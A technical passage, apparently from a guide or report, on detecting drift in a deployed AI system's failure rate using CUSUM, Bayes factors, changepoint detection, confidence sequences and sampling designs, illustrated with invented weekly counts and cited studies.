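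CUSUM's weakness is that the operator has to choose the raised rate, *p*<sub>1</sub>, in advance. In the example, the break-even rate is 1.44%. If the true rate rises to only 1.3%, the total falls by an average of 1.0 a week and reaches the alarm level only through a chance run of failures. Setting *p*<sub>1</sub> to 1.5% lowers the break-even rate to 1.23%, and the alarm for the invented data still comes in week 10. The final total is 12.2 instead of 15.0, so preparing for a smaller change has little disadvantage here. The operator should therefore set *p*<sub>1</sub> to the smallest raised rate that would matter.

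CUSUM can also score conversations one at a time. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version that hospitals use to follow patients' outcomes, and the risk-adjusted form gives each patient a separate expected risk. An AI operator could similarly give each conversation an expected risk of failure based on its task type. If hard tasks became more common, the expected number of failures would rise too, and the CUSUM total would climb only if the system did worse than expected on the tasks it received.

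### The cumulative Bayes factor

An operator who has no particular raised rate in mind can compare the usual forecast with a vaguer one, which comes from the same model with much more forgetting in the current week. Mike West proposed this comparison in 1986, and West and Harrison extended it to a wide class of forecasting models in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models* (1986). *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) works out the method for Poisson counts, where the two forecasts have the same mean but different widths.

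The weekly Bayes factor is the probability of the observed count under the usual forecast divided by its probability under the vaguer one:

$$H_t=\frac{P_{\text{usual}}(k_t)}{P_{\text{vague}}(k_t)}.$$

Values below 1 favour the vaguer forecast and so suggest that something has changed. The cumulative Bayes factor *L<sub>t</sub>* multiplies these values together for as long as the evidence is unfavourable:

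$$L_t=H_t\,\min(1,\,L_{t-1}).$$

The monitor also records the run length, the number of weeks in the current product. The 2016 paper suggests an alarm when *L<sub>t</sub>* falls to 0.1 or the run length reaches 4. The paper treats a single count with *H<sub>t</sub>* of 0.1 or less as a possible outlier and leaves it out of the update. An AI operator should investigate such a count before discarding it, since a temporary fault would look the same as an outlier.

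The table uses a discount factor of 0.8 for the usual forecast and 0.1 for the vaguer one.

| Week | Weekly Bayes factor | Cumulative Bayes factor | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 11 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 4 |

The run length alone triggers the alarm, in week 12. The cumulative Bayes factor never gets close to 0.1, partly because the usual forecast keeps adapting to the high counts. The vaguer forecast is also a weak alternative because it allows for a fall in the rate as well as a rise.

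The update is the same as CUSUM's. Taking the negative logarithm of *L<sub>t</sub>* turns the product into a sum that restarts whenever the evidence favours the usual model. Harrison and Veerapen (1994), in *A bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums*, observe that a one-sided CUSUM is in many cases equivalent to a series of sequential probability ratio tests, each of which adds up log ratios until they favour one hypothesis strongly enough. The main practical choice is therefore which alternative to test against. CUSUM tests against a specific higher rate, so it detects a change faster when that rate is roughly right.

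The 2016 paper applied the method to visitors moving between sections of the Fox News website on a February morning in 2015. When the flow from the homepage to the world news section jumped, the monitor intervened three times within a few minutes. The run length triggered two later interventions, which suggested a gradual drift. The paper presents this as an illustration. Without an independent record of when the flow changed, the example cannot show how often the alarms were right.

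The result also depends on how vague the rival forecast is. In week 9, a discount factor of 0.1 gives a Bayes factor of 0.73, which is slight evidence against the usual model. A discount factor of 0.01 gives 1.6, which favours the usual model, because the rival spreads its probability so thinly that even 17 failures fit it badly. *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models* (Billio, Casarin and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing the discount factor can reverse the conclusion about a single observation. The paper's remedies include taking the smallest Bayes factor over a range of discount factors, averaging over the range, and choosing the discount factor from the error rates it would produce. At the least, the operator should fix the discount factor before seeing the counts.

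### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM and the cumulative Bayes factor signal a change but do not estimate the new rate. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do both by keeping a probability for every possible date of the last change. They assume that the data fall into runs with a constant rate, and that each new run's rate is drawn anew from the prior.

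Let *h* be the prior probability that the rate changes before any given batch, which statisticians call the hazard. If changes come once in λ batches on average, and are no more likely after a long run than a short one, then *h* = 1/λ. Let *w<sub>t</sub>*(*s*) be the probability, after week *t*, that the current run began in week *s*. The update is

$$w_t(s)\propto(1-h)\,w_{t-1}(s)\,P(k_t\mid k_s,\dots,k_{t-1})\quad\text{for } s<t,$$

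$$w_t(t)\propto h\,P(k_t\mid\text{prior}).$$

The operator rescales the results so that they sum to one. Each *P* is a beta-binomial forecast that uses only the counts from its own run. A start date therefore gains weight if the counts since that date predicted the latest count well.

The forecast for the next week is a mixture over all the start dates and the possibility of a new change:

$$P(k_{t+1})=(1-h)\sum_{s}w_t(s)\,P(k_{t+1}\mid k_s,\dots,k_t)+h\,P(k_{t+1}\mid\text{prior}).$$

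The table shows the results for all twelve weeks, assuming that the rate changes once every 50 weeks on average and that each new rate has a Beta(1, 99) prior.

| After week | No change since week 1 | Current run began in week 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | – |
| 9 | 93% | 2% |
| 10 | 58% | 24% |
| 11 | 24% | 48% |
| 12 | 3% | 68% |

If the operator acts when a change is more likely than not, the alarm comes in week 11. By week 12, most of the remaining probability is on week 10 as the date of the change. The model's average forecast for week 13 is 19 failures, compared with 16 from a discount factor of 0.8 and 13 from a constant rate. Changepoint detection can drop the old data almost completely after a jump, which a constant discount factor cannot do.

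The probability of no change depends on the prior for how often the rate changes and the prior for each new rate. If the first prior assumed one change in 200 weeks, the probability of no change after week 12 would be about one in nine. If each new rate had a Beta(½, ½) prior, it would be about one in five, because that prior puts most of its probability on rates far above 2%. The prior for new rates should therefore cover the failure rates that the operator thinks plausible and little else.

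Adams and MacKay tested the method on three real datasets. They modelled one, the record of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, as weekly Poisson counts. In another, measurements taken while drilling a well, they found that the estimated changes matched visible jumps. These demonstrations did not measure false alarms or detection delays.

The hazard need not be constant. Katz suggests raising it around known events such as launches and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods. Choosing the events is difficult. Zhang and Esposito reconstructed 27 dated groups of changes in about five months from the code history of the interviewing agent Zara. An operator who raised the hazard for each group would have it raised most weeks. The hazard must also stay above zero between releases, because quality can change without a release, as Zara's did around 1 June.

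Because every run gets a fresh rate, the model gives no extra probability to a system returning to its old rate after a repair. Ross adds this possibility in a version where the process alternates between a fixed normal state and bad periods that each have their own rate. The monitor then calculates the probability that the process is currently normal. In one simulated example with 500 items a batch, the defect rate rose from 1% to 1.5% after batch 50, returned to 1% after batch 100, and rose to 2% after batch 150. With a threshold of 50%, the alarm turned on at batch 61, turned off at batch 115, and turned on again at batch 153.

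Ross also tested the method on simulated times between failures. It detected a sudden fourfold rise in the failure rate after 6.6 observations on average. When the rate climbed to the same level over 50 observations, the alarm came 23 observations after the climb began. When the rate halved, the method missed the first bad period in 77% of runs, because the prior for bad periods favored higher rates. An operator who also wants to detect improvements, which can reveal a broken grader, needs a prior that covers both increases and decreases.

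### How forgetting hides a slow rise

Suppose the true failure rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 50 weeks, or 0.02 percentage points a week, and that every count equals its expected value, to leave chance aside. With a discount factor of 0.8, the forecast settles about five weeks behind the true rate. It is then too low by about 0.1 percentage points, or one failure per batch, while its standard deviation is about 4 failures.

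The tail check with forgetting therefore gives no alarm during the year. Neither does the cumulative Bayes factor, because each week's count is so close to the forecast that it favours the usual model. Real, noisy counts would set off an occasional alarm, but hardly more often than if the rate had stayed at 1%. The model tracks the rise well, and the estimate on the operator's chart ends the year near 2%, but the alarm misses the rise because it compares each week only with the recent past.

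A fixed reference solves this. In the same example, a CUSUM comparing rates of 1% and 2% starts to climb in week 23 and passes 5 in week 31, when the true rate is 1.6%. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds 1.5% passes one half in about week 30. The posterior gives old data less weight, but the check still detects the rise because the 1.5% limit is fixed. The tail check with a frozen baseline is less predictable, because it needs 20 failures in a week, and about 12% of weeks would reach that number halfway through the rise.

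Ross freezes the normal state because new data from a deteriorating process could otherwise shift what counts as normal. The operator can still use forgetting to estimate the current rate, as long as the alarm compares that estimate or the new counts with a fixed reference. The reference should change only when someone decides to change it, for example after accepting a new release with a different failure rate. If it resets automatically after every alarm, as in BD3, the system's worse performance can become the new normal without anyone having agreed to it.

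The table shows how each rule copes with different kinds of drift.

| Rule | Sudden, large rise | Small rise that lasts | Slow rise | Short, temporary rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail check, frozen baseline | Usually detects it within a few weeks | Slow, because it judges each week alone | Detects it once the rate is well above the baseline | Detects it if one week is extreme |
| Tail check, with forgetting | Detects it in the first weeks or not at all | Usually misses it | Misses it | Detects it if one week is extreme |
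| Probability above a limit | Detects it after a few weeks if the rate passes the limit | Misses it below the limit | Detects it around the time the rate passes the limit | Often misses it, because the estimate lags |
| CUSUM, fixed rates | Detects it quickly | Detects it if the rate is above the break-even point | Detects it some weeks after the break-even point | Detects it if enough evidence builds up first |
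| Cumulative Bayes factor, with forgetting | Detects extreme counts at once | Sometimes detects it through the run length | Usually misses it | Flags an extreme week as a possible outlier |
| Online changepoint detection | Detects it quickly and estimates the date | Needs many weeks | Detects it late, as one or more steps | Detects it if it lasts long enough, and treats the recovery as another change |

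## False alarms, detection delay and sample size

The alarm threshold determines how often a stable system triggers a false alarm and how long a real change goes unnoticed. The operator can calculate both before collecting any data, and may find that the planned sample is too small to be useful.

### What a weekly check costs

Suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever the week's count is in the highest 5% of what a stable system would produce. The probability of at least one false alarm in *t* weeks is

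$$1-(1-0.05)^t,$$

which is 40% after 10 weeks, 51% after 14 and 93% after a year. Even a 1% check has a 41% chance of a false alarm within a year. With separate 1% checks on 20 task types, about 18% of weeks would bring a false alarm.

The false-alarm interval is the average number of batches between alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of batches from a real change to the alarm, including the batch that triggers it. If each week's batch is judged separately, both equal one divided by the weekly chance of an alarm, so a 5% chance gives an average wait of 20 weeks. The table gives the exact binomial results for 1,000 conversations a week and a normal failure rate of 1%.

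| Alarm at this many failures or more | False-alarm interval | Delay if the rate rises to 2% | Delay if the rate rises to 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 18 | 72 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 20 | 300 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 22 | 1,500 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 73 weeks |

Raising the threshold from 16 to 20 makes false alarms about 14 times rarer. It delays detection of a doubling in the failure rate by less than a week, but delays detection of the smaller rise by 20 weeks. A strict threshold therefore has little downside only if the operator is willing to miss small changes.

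### Whether looking often weakens the evidence

Statisticians disagree about whether an operator who looks at the data every week has to adjust for the repeated looks. Bayesians argue that no adjustment is needed, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the counts, and the operator's reason for stopping doesn't change how probable those counts are at each failure rate. If the model and prior are right, the rate really is above a limit on 80% of the occasions when the monitor gives an 80% probability that it is, however the operator chose when to look.

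The objection is that the 80% is an average over all the rates the prior allows, whereas the operator has one system with one rate. In the invented data, the frozen baseline from weeks 1 to 8 gives a 0.6% chance of 20 or more failures next week, averaged over its posterior. Such a count would occur less than once in 4,000 weeks if the true rate were 0.8%, but once in 48 weeks if it were 1.2%. Both rates lie inside the posterior's 95% interval, so the operator can't tell from the baseline data which frequency to expect.

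An alarm based on the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds a limit has no false-alarm guarantee when the true rate is exactly at the limit. With a smooth prior, that probability keeps fluctuating between 0 and 1 as data arrive, so it will eventually pass 95% or any other threshold below 100%.

I think both arguments are correct, but they concern different quantities. The operator needs the posterior to decide how to respond to this week's evidence, and the false-alarm frequency to decide how many investigations the team can handle. Estimating that frequency requires simulating the whole alarm rule at several fixed failure rates.

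### Betting against a stable rate

Some tests do cap the probability of a false alarm, however often the operator checks the results. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a Python package that tracks AI quality metrics, explains them as bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For example, if nothing has changed, an alarm set to go off at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

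One such bet multiplies the wealth each week by the probability of that week's failure count at a 2% failure rate, divided by its probability at 1%. This multiplier is also a Bayes factor, so some Bayesian alarms carry a guarantee too. Suppose the rate can only be 1% or 2%, and the alarm goes off when the posterior probability of 2% reaches 90%. With prior odds of 9:1 against the higher rate, the wealth must reach 81 to trigger the alarm, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 81. With even prior odds, the same 90% threshold requires a wealth of only 9, which raises the limit to 1 in 9.

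A long stable period makes this test slow to react. On the invented data, a gambler who started in week 1 would have lost nearly everything by week 8 and would still have only 0.00005 units in week 12. A gambler who started in week 9 would have 614 units after week 10.

Starting a new bet every week and raising an alarm when any bet reaches 1/δ solves the problem. Some bet will eventually reach 1/δ by luck, so the guarantee changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) cites a 1971 result by the statistician Gary Lorden that the false-alarm interval is then at least 1/δ batches. With the multiplier above, this procedure is the CUSUM with an alarm level of ln(1/δ), which is 4.6 for an interval of at least 100 weeks.

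A confidence sequence uses the same idea to estimate the failure rate. It gives an interval after each batch, and the probability that all the intervals contain the true rate is at least 1 − δ. Each interval consists of the rates against which no bet has yet reached 1/δ. An ordinary 95% interval guarantees its coverage only for a single sample size fixed in advance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the difference by simulating a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They computed lower bounds on the probability of heads with a nominal error rate of 10%, and updated them as the number of tosses grew to 1,000. Before long, the ordinary bound had been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs, while the betting bound stayed within the 10% limit. Dividing the 10% among the repeated checks also kept the error rate within the limit, but it gave looser bounds because it doesn't account for the overlap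 between successive checks.

### Testing for a harmful rise

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor from these bounds that ignores harmless changes. It has three steps:

1. Take a labelled sample from before deployment and compute an upper bound on the normal failure rate.
2. As labelled outputs arrive, keep a confidence sequence for the average failure rate since deployment, and take its lower bound.
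3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

If the two bounds have error probabilities of δ<sub>S</sub> and δ<sub>T</sub>, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most their sum. The labelled outputs must be independent, but the failure rate may drift in any way.

In one simulation, a shift in the mix of two classes made a classifier less accurate. The tolerance was 5 percentage points, and a baseline sample of 1,000 put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the estimate. The error rate therefore typically had to rise by more than 7.5 points to trigger an alarm. The monitor detected the change sooner with bounds that adapted to the variance of the data than with bounds that assumed the worst case. It also consistently detected a rise that came in steps of 200 observations.

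On images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, only a shift in the digit's position consistently did harm, though it is arguably the mildest of the tested distortions to a human eye. This illustrates why one should measure failures directly instead of judging how unusual the inputs look. But these are large changes in common errors. In the invented data, even 8,000 baseline conversations leave the upper bound at about 1.2%, and any tolerance is added to that.

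In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) address the problem that a long history makes a monitor slow to respond to change. Their method doesn't require knowing the failure rate before or after the change. It maintains one confidence sequence that runs forward from the first observation, and at every step builds another that runs backward from the latest. After a change, the forward sequence still reflects the old rate while the backward one converges on the new rate, and the method raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. If each sequence has error probability α, the false-alarm interval is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, so guaranteeing an interval of 100 requires α of about 0.5%.

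The upper limit on the average detection delay doesn't keep growing with the length of the stable period before the change, provided that this period was long enough to estimate the old value. If the value changes after one observation, no method can detect the change. In simulations of five kinds of change, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the change's size, as the theory predicts.

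Not knowing the rates makes detection much slower, though. In one trial, the mean of normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 moved from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later. If both means are known, the first-order formula derived below gives a delay of about 173 observations, even for a false-alarm interval of a million observations. An operator who has a good baseline and knows the smallest rise that matters should use both.

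### Combining human and model marks

All these tests need trustworthy marks, and human ones are scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule but add model-graded outputs to the estimate. Suppose a person and a model both mark *n* outputs in a batch, and the model alone marks *N* others. The estimated failure rate is

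$$\hat p=\bar y_n+\eta\,(\bar g_N-\bar g_n),$$

where *ȳ<sub>n</sub>* is the share that the person marked as failures, and *ḡ<sub>n</sub>* and *ḡ<sub>N</sub>* are the shares that the model flagged in the two groups. The bracket averages zero whatever mistakes the model makes, so the estimate stays unbiased. It also cancels some of the luck of the draw, because if the human-marked outputs happen to include many failures, the model usually flags many of them too. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the model. It must come from earlier batches only, or the guarantee fails.

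For rare failures, the gain depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the failure rate is 1% and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, 100 human marks and 1,000 model-only marks, combined with the best η, give the same precision as 210 human marks alone. At 98.5% specificity, they match only 143. Even at the higher specificity, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which is far too large to track a rate of 1%.

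Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered exam-style questions. Each time step had one answer marked by a human and 15 marked by a grader model, and harder questions began at step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor that used both kinds of marks raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one that used only human marks at about step 530, so the grader's marks shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. When the monitor tuned η during the run, a better grader brought the average alarm forward from step 509 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) to step 450 (GPT-4.1).

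The model's marks can also slow detection, because the combined estimate can lie anywhere from −η to 1 + η instead of 0 to 1, and a wider range requires wider bounds. Zhang and colleagues show that the method helps only if the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of these wider bounds.

More seriously, the batch version can take years to detect a small rise in a rare failure. It treats each batch's estimate as a single observation, so the weekly excesses over the threshold must add up to at least ln(1/δ<sub>T</sub>) before it raises an alarm. That sum is 1.6 when δ<sub>T</sub> = 0.2, as in most of the paper's experiments. A failure rate one percentage point above the threshold would therefore take at least 161 weeks to detect, however many outputs the operator marked each week. Updating after every marked output avoids this minimum delay. By the paper's approximation for human marks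 alone, a rise from a known limit of 1% to 2% would then take about 840 marks to detect at the best setting.

A simulated example in GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* also shows that limiting false alarms can delay detection. Each week, a model marks 100 conversations and people also mark 20 of them. The limit on the hallucination rate is 30%. With the true rate steady at 28%, separate weekly intervals raised four false alarms in 50 weeks, and the combined monitor raised none. In a second run, the true rate started climbing after week 15 and passed the limit in week 18. The combined monitor raised an alarm in week 38, when the true rate was 55%. GLIDE allowed a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarm further.

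### How long detection takes

When both rates are known, a simple formula gives the approximate delay. After the failure rate rises from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>, each output adds to the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, on average,

$$D=p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from the new rate become distinguishable from data at the old one. A batch of *n* outputs adds *nD*. For a false-alarm interval of at least *A* batches, the wealth has to reach *A*, so its logarithm has to reach ln *A*. The delay is therefore roughly

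$$\frac{\ln A}{n\,D}\ \text{batches}.$$

Shekhar and Ramdas cite Lorden's proof that no method can have a shorter worst-case delay in the limit as false alarms become very rare. This limit may not be a good approximation when a false alarm occurs about once in 100 weeks, so the table compares the formula with a direct calculation. The calculation tracks the CUSUM total from week to week as a Markov chain, using Poisson counts and an alarm level chosen to give that false alarm rate. The batch size is 1,000.

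| Rise in failure rate | *D* | Delay by the formula | Delay by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 1.2 weeks | about 1.5 weeks |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.00039 | 12 weeks | about 7 weeks |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.000039 | 119 weeks | about 25 weeks |

The formula slightly underestimates the delay in the first row, because an alarm can only come at the end of a week. In the last row it greatly overestimates the delay. Its 119 weeks is longer than the average wait for an alarm that goes off at random once every 100 weeks on average. The error comes from setting the alarm level too high. A level of ln 100, or 4.6, guarantees an average of at least 100 weeks between false alarms, but when failures are this rare the actual average would be thousands of weeks. A level of 1.5 is enough to keep the average at 100 weeks or more.

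The shorter delay comes with weaker evidence behind each alarm. At a level of 1.5, an alarm requires the recent counts to be only about 4.5 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the old one. In the last row, the operator would see about five failures between the change and the alarm. If doublings are rare, many of these alarms will be false, and the operator should treat them as a reason to sample more.

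For planning, the operator can solve the formula for *n*. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% within four weeks takes about 3,000 conversations a week. Small rises are also slow to detect, even when failures are more common. A rise from 1% to 1.3% has a *D* of 0.00042, so it takes about as long to detect as a doubling from 0.1%.

### Finding rare failures with fewer marks

When random sampling is too expensive, the operator can use stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups, samples more heavily from those where failures are likely, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic. The estimate is most precise when each group's sample size is proportional to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its outcomes.

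How much this helps depends on how concentrated the failures are. Suppose a fifth of the traffic fails 3% of the time and the rest fails 0.5% of the time. The best split reduces the variance by only 17%. Now suppose the overall rate is 0.1%, and 90% of the failures come from 1% of the traffic. The best split of 1,000 marks puts 223 on that 1%, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 6,100 random marks.

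The weak point is the group of tasks that looks safe. In the second case, the other 777 marks would include a failure in fewer than one batch in ten, but a single failure would add 0.13 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than the true rate itself. A new kind of failure among supposedly safe tasks would also take longer to notice than under random sampling.

In importance sampling, the operator draws outputs from a modified system that fails more often, then weights each failure by how much less probable it is under the real system. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine this method with extrapolation. They mention an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%.

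ALE applies when a developer has fine-tuned a model to make some failure rarer. It works in three steps:

1. **Amplify.** At each token, take the difference between the log-probabilities of the base model *M* and the fine-tuned model *N*, and push the model along it:

$$\log p_\alpha=\log p_M+\alpha\,(\log p_M-\log p_N)-\log Z_\alpha.$$

Here *Z<sub>α</sub>* makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the base model, and larger values undo the fine-tuning more strongly.

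2. **Locate.** Generate unlabelled outputs at several values of α and measure how far each version has moved from the base model. This indicates where failures become common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a roughly straight line.

3. **Estimate.** Mark about 1,000 outputs at the chosen value, α\*. The share of failures gives the rate there, *P*\*. The token probabilities of the failures show how quickly they become more common as α rises, which gives the slope *s*. The estimate at any other setting β is then

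$$\hat P(\beta)=P^*e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}.$$

In the paper's main example, the model should compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. At α\* = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 outputs. Measuring the base and fine-tuned rates directly took a few hundred thousand outputs. Across 41 targets with rates down to about 1 in 100,000, 37 ALE estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts.

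Importance sampling on the same outputs was often as good as ALE or better, but it could fail badly. In one coding task, none of the real model's failing programs appeared among the amplified failures, and the weighted estimate was 77 times too low, while ALE's extrapolation was 1.3 times too high. ALE also had large errors elsewhere, including one estimate that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues could identify the tasks where importance sampling would fail only because they already had the direct counts.

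ALE can't serve as a drift monitor, because an error of a factor of three would hide a doubling of the failure rate. It also needs the token probabilities of both models, and the evidence for it comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code with fixed prompts. Its estimates are better used to set a starting prior. They were within a factor of three in 37 of 41 cases (90%), which is the accuracy that the gamma prior for pre-release forecasts assumed. The prior should be wider than that if real users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

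### How often to collect a batch

The operator also has to decide how far apart the batches should be. Zhang and Esposito treat this as a trade-off between the cost of a batch, *c*, and the cost of acting on outdated information. If the variance of the true rate grows by *q* a week, then with *h* weeks between batches the average extra variance is *qh*/2. Let κ be the weekly cost of each unit of variance. The weekly cost is then

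$$\frac{c}{h}+\frac{\kappa q h}{2},$$

plus a term for sampling error. Ignoring that term, the cost is lowest at

$$h^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}.$$

If a batch costs \$2,000 and κ*q* is \$250 in weekly units, the best interval is √16, or four weeks, at a cost of \$1,000 a week. Slightly different intervals cost little more, with three weeks at \$1,042 a week and six weeks at \$1,083, but weekly batches would cost \$2,125. The best interval grows with the square root of the batch cost, so it doubles when a batch costs four times as much.

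The short formula holds when sampling error is small compared with the drift between batches, which is often not the case for rare failures. In the invented data, a discount factor of 0.8 implies that *q* is a twentieth of the sampling variance, so four weeks of drift add up to only a fifth of that variance. With the same costs, Zhang and Esposito's full expression gives an interval of a little over two weeks, because frequent batches also average out sampling error. A four-week interval would cost about 8% more.

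The hardest input is κ, because it depends on what the operator would do with a better estimate. Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value, whatever its size or timing, if its findings can't affect repairs. The formula also assumes gradual drift. An operator who is mainly worried about a sudden failure should base the interval on the longest delay they can accept, since no alarm can go off before the next batch arrives.

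## The stable-process assumptions and how to tell which one has failed

An alarm shows only that the counts no longer fit the forecast. The forecast assumes that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, the mix of use and the grading stay the same, and nobody changes their behaviour because of the monitor. If any of these assumptions fails, it can set off the same alarm, and some failed assumptions prevent an alarm that should sound.

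### A constant rate in the baseline period

If the failure rate was already changing during the baseline period, the frozen forecast is based on an average that no longer matches the current rate. Suppose a new system's failure rate falls from 1.4% to 0.6% over an eight-week baseline period. The forecast is then about 1.0%, so the rate could rise by two thirds before reaching it.

The dispersion statistic tests for this by comparing the scatter of the baseline counts with the scatter that chance would produce:

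$$X^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(k_t-n_t\hat p)^2}{n_t\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

where *p̂* is the pooled failure rate over the *T* batches. For a stable process, *X*² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *T* − 1 degrees of freedom, so it averages *T* − 1. The first eight weeks of the invented data give 2.8 on 7 degrees of freedom. A stable process would exceed that about nine times in ten, so the baseline passes. All twelve weeks give 22.7 on 11 degrees of freedom, which a stable process would reach only about 2% of the time.

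A value far below the degrees of freedom is also a warning, because it suggests that the batches are not fresh random samples. For example, a fixed test set on which the same ten prompts always fail would give a value of exactly zero.

When the baseline is short, passing the test is only weak evidence that the rate is constant. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.8% to 1.2% over eight weeks, the statistic averages 8.4 instead of 7, but it has to reach 14.1 to be significant at the 5% level. The test would detect this rise about one time in nine. Its power is low partly because it ignores the order of the weeks; shuffling all twelve would leave the statistic at 22.7.

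A trend test uses the order of the weeks. It divides Σ(*t* − *t̄*)*k<sub>t</sub>* by its standard deviation, where *t̄* is the middle of the period, and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. The result for the first eight weeks of the invented data is 0.1, so they show no trend. A one-sided trend test would detect the climb from 0.8% to 1.2% about one time in three. If the climb continued at the same pace for sixteen weeks, the test would detect it about nine times in ten, so extending the baseline helps more than changing the test.

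A third check is to look for long runs of weeks on the same side of the average. In the invented data, the twelve-week average is 13.25 failures, and the first eight weeks are all below it.

Zhang and Esposito tested stability on the interviewing agent Zara by fitting the local-level model and checking whether the variance of its weekly steps could be zero. For critical failures, they rejected a constant rate (p = 0.002). The typical step was 0.93 percentage points a week (95% interval 0.26 to 2.11). When they let the rate jump freely at the three production releases and at an unexplained step in late May, they could no longer reject a constant rate for the remaining batches (p = 0.16). An operator can use the same method to check whether a baseline is stable apart from a few known events.

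If a baseline fails, the operator should look for weeks with an identifiable cause, such as an outage, and leave out only those. Dropping a week just because its count was high makes the alarm limits too tight. If no cause turns up, the operator should either add more weeks to the baseline or use a forecast that allows the failure rate to change.

### Does a fixed model hold still?

A pinned model version with a fixed prompt should have a constant failure rate. *Agents of Discovery*, a 2025 paper on AI agents for data analysis, reports that GPT-4.1's average results on one prompt were relatively stable over five days. One day had five failed runs and another had four, which the paper describes as normal fluctuation, but a five-day test could reveal only a large change.

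Tschisgale and Wulff ran a much longer test in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). They gave one version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, and scored 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.63, with no trend, and weekly averages barely changed. They also reported daily and weekly cycles that accounted for 20% of the variance between time points, and suggested that providers might reduce quality under heavy load.

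The evidence for those cycles is weaker than it looks. The analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies at the 5% level, so about four would pass by chance, and six did. The average scores also varied about as much as they would have without cycles. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.0068 with no cycles. The published figures imply an actual variance of about 0.0069. If cycles had made up a fifth of the variance, it would have been about 0.0083.

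The lack of a trend is the more useful result for an operator, although it comes from one question and one model. Spreading each batch evenly over a whole week would cancel the effect of any daily or weekly cycle and requires no extra samples.

### Independent failures

Failures often come in groups. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons from earlier work on conventional software. Successive inputs can be similar enough that they all fall in the region where a program fails, one failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and the conditions of use can get steadily harder. Language models can also fail in groups when they carry memory from one task to the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore assume independence only for tasks that each start in a fresh session, and exclude long-context and agentic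 work, where one task's outcome can affect the next.

Positive correlation makes counts more variable than the binomial model predicts. Suppose each user contributes *m* conversations to the batch, and ρ is the correlation between failures in any two of them. Each conversation has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair from the same user adds a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Adding these up multiplies the variance of the whole count by

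$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of a user's conversations, the variance rises by 45%. Such a correlation is easy to overlook. At a 1% failure rate, it means that if one of a user's conversations fails, another has a 6% chance of failing.

The standard deviation of the weekly count rises from 3.15 failures to 3.8, but false alarms increase by much more. An alarm set at 20 failures goes off about once in 300 weeks under the binomial model at a 1% rate. With the extra variance, it goes off about once in 70 weeks if the counts follow a negative binomial distribution.

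The dispersion statistic is also a poor test for correlated failures. Over eight weeks, it would detect a 45% increase in variance only about one time in five. Counting pairs of failures from the same user works much better. If 100 users contribute ten conversations each, independent failures would produce about four such pairs in eight weeks, while a within-user correlation of 0.05 would produce about 21. The operator can also count pairs of failures that share an hour, a document or a tool.

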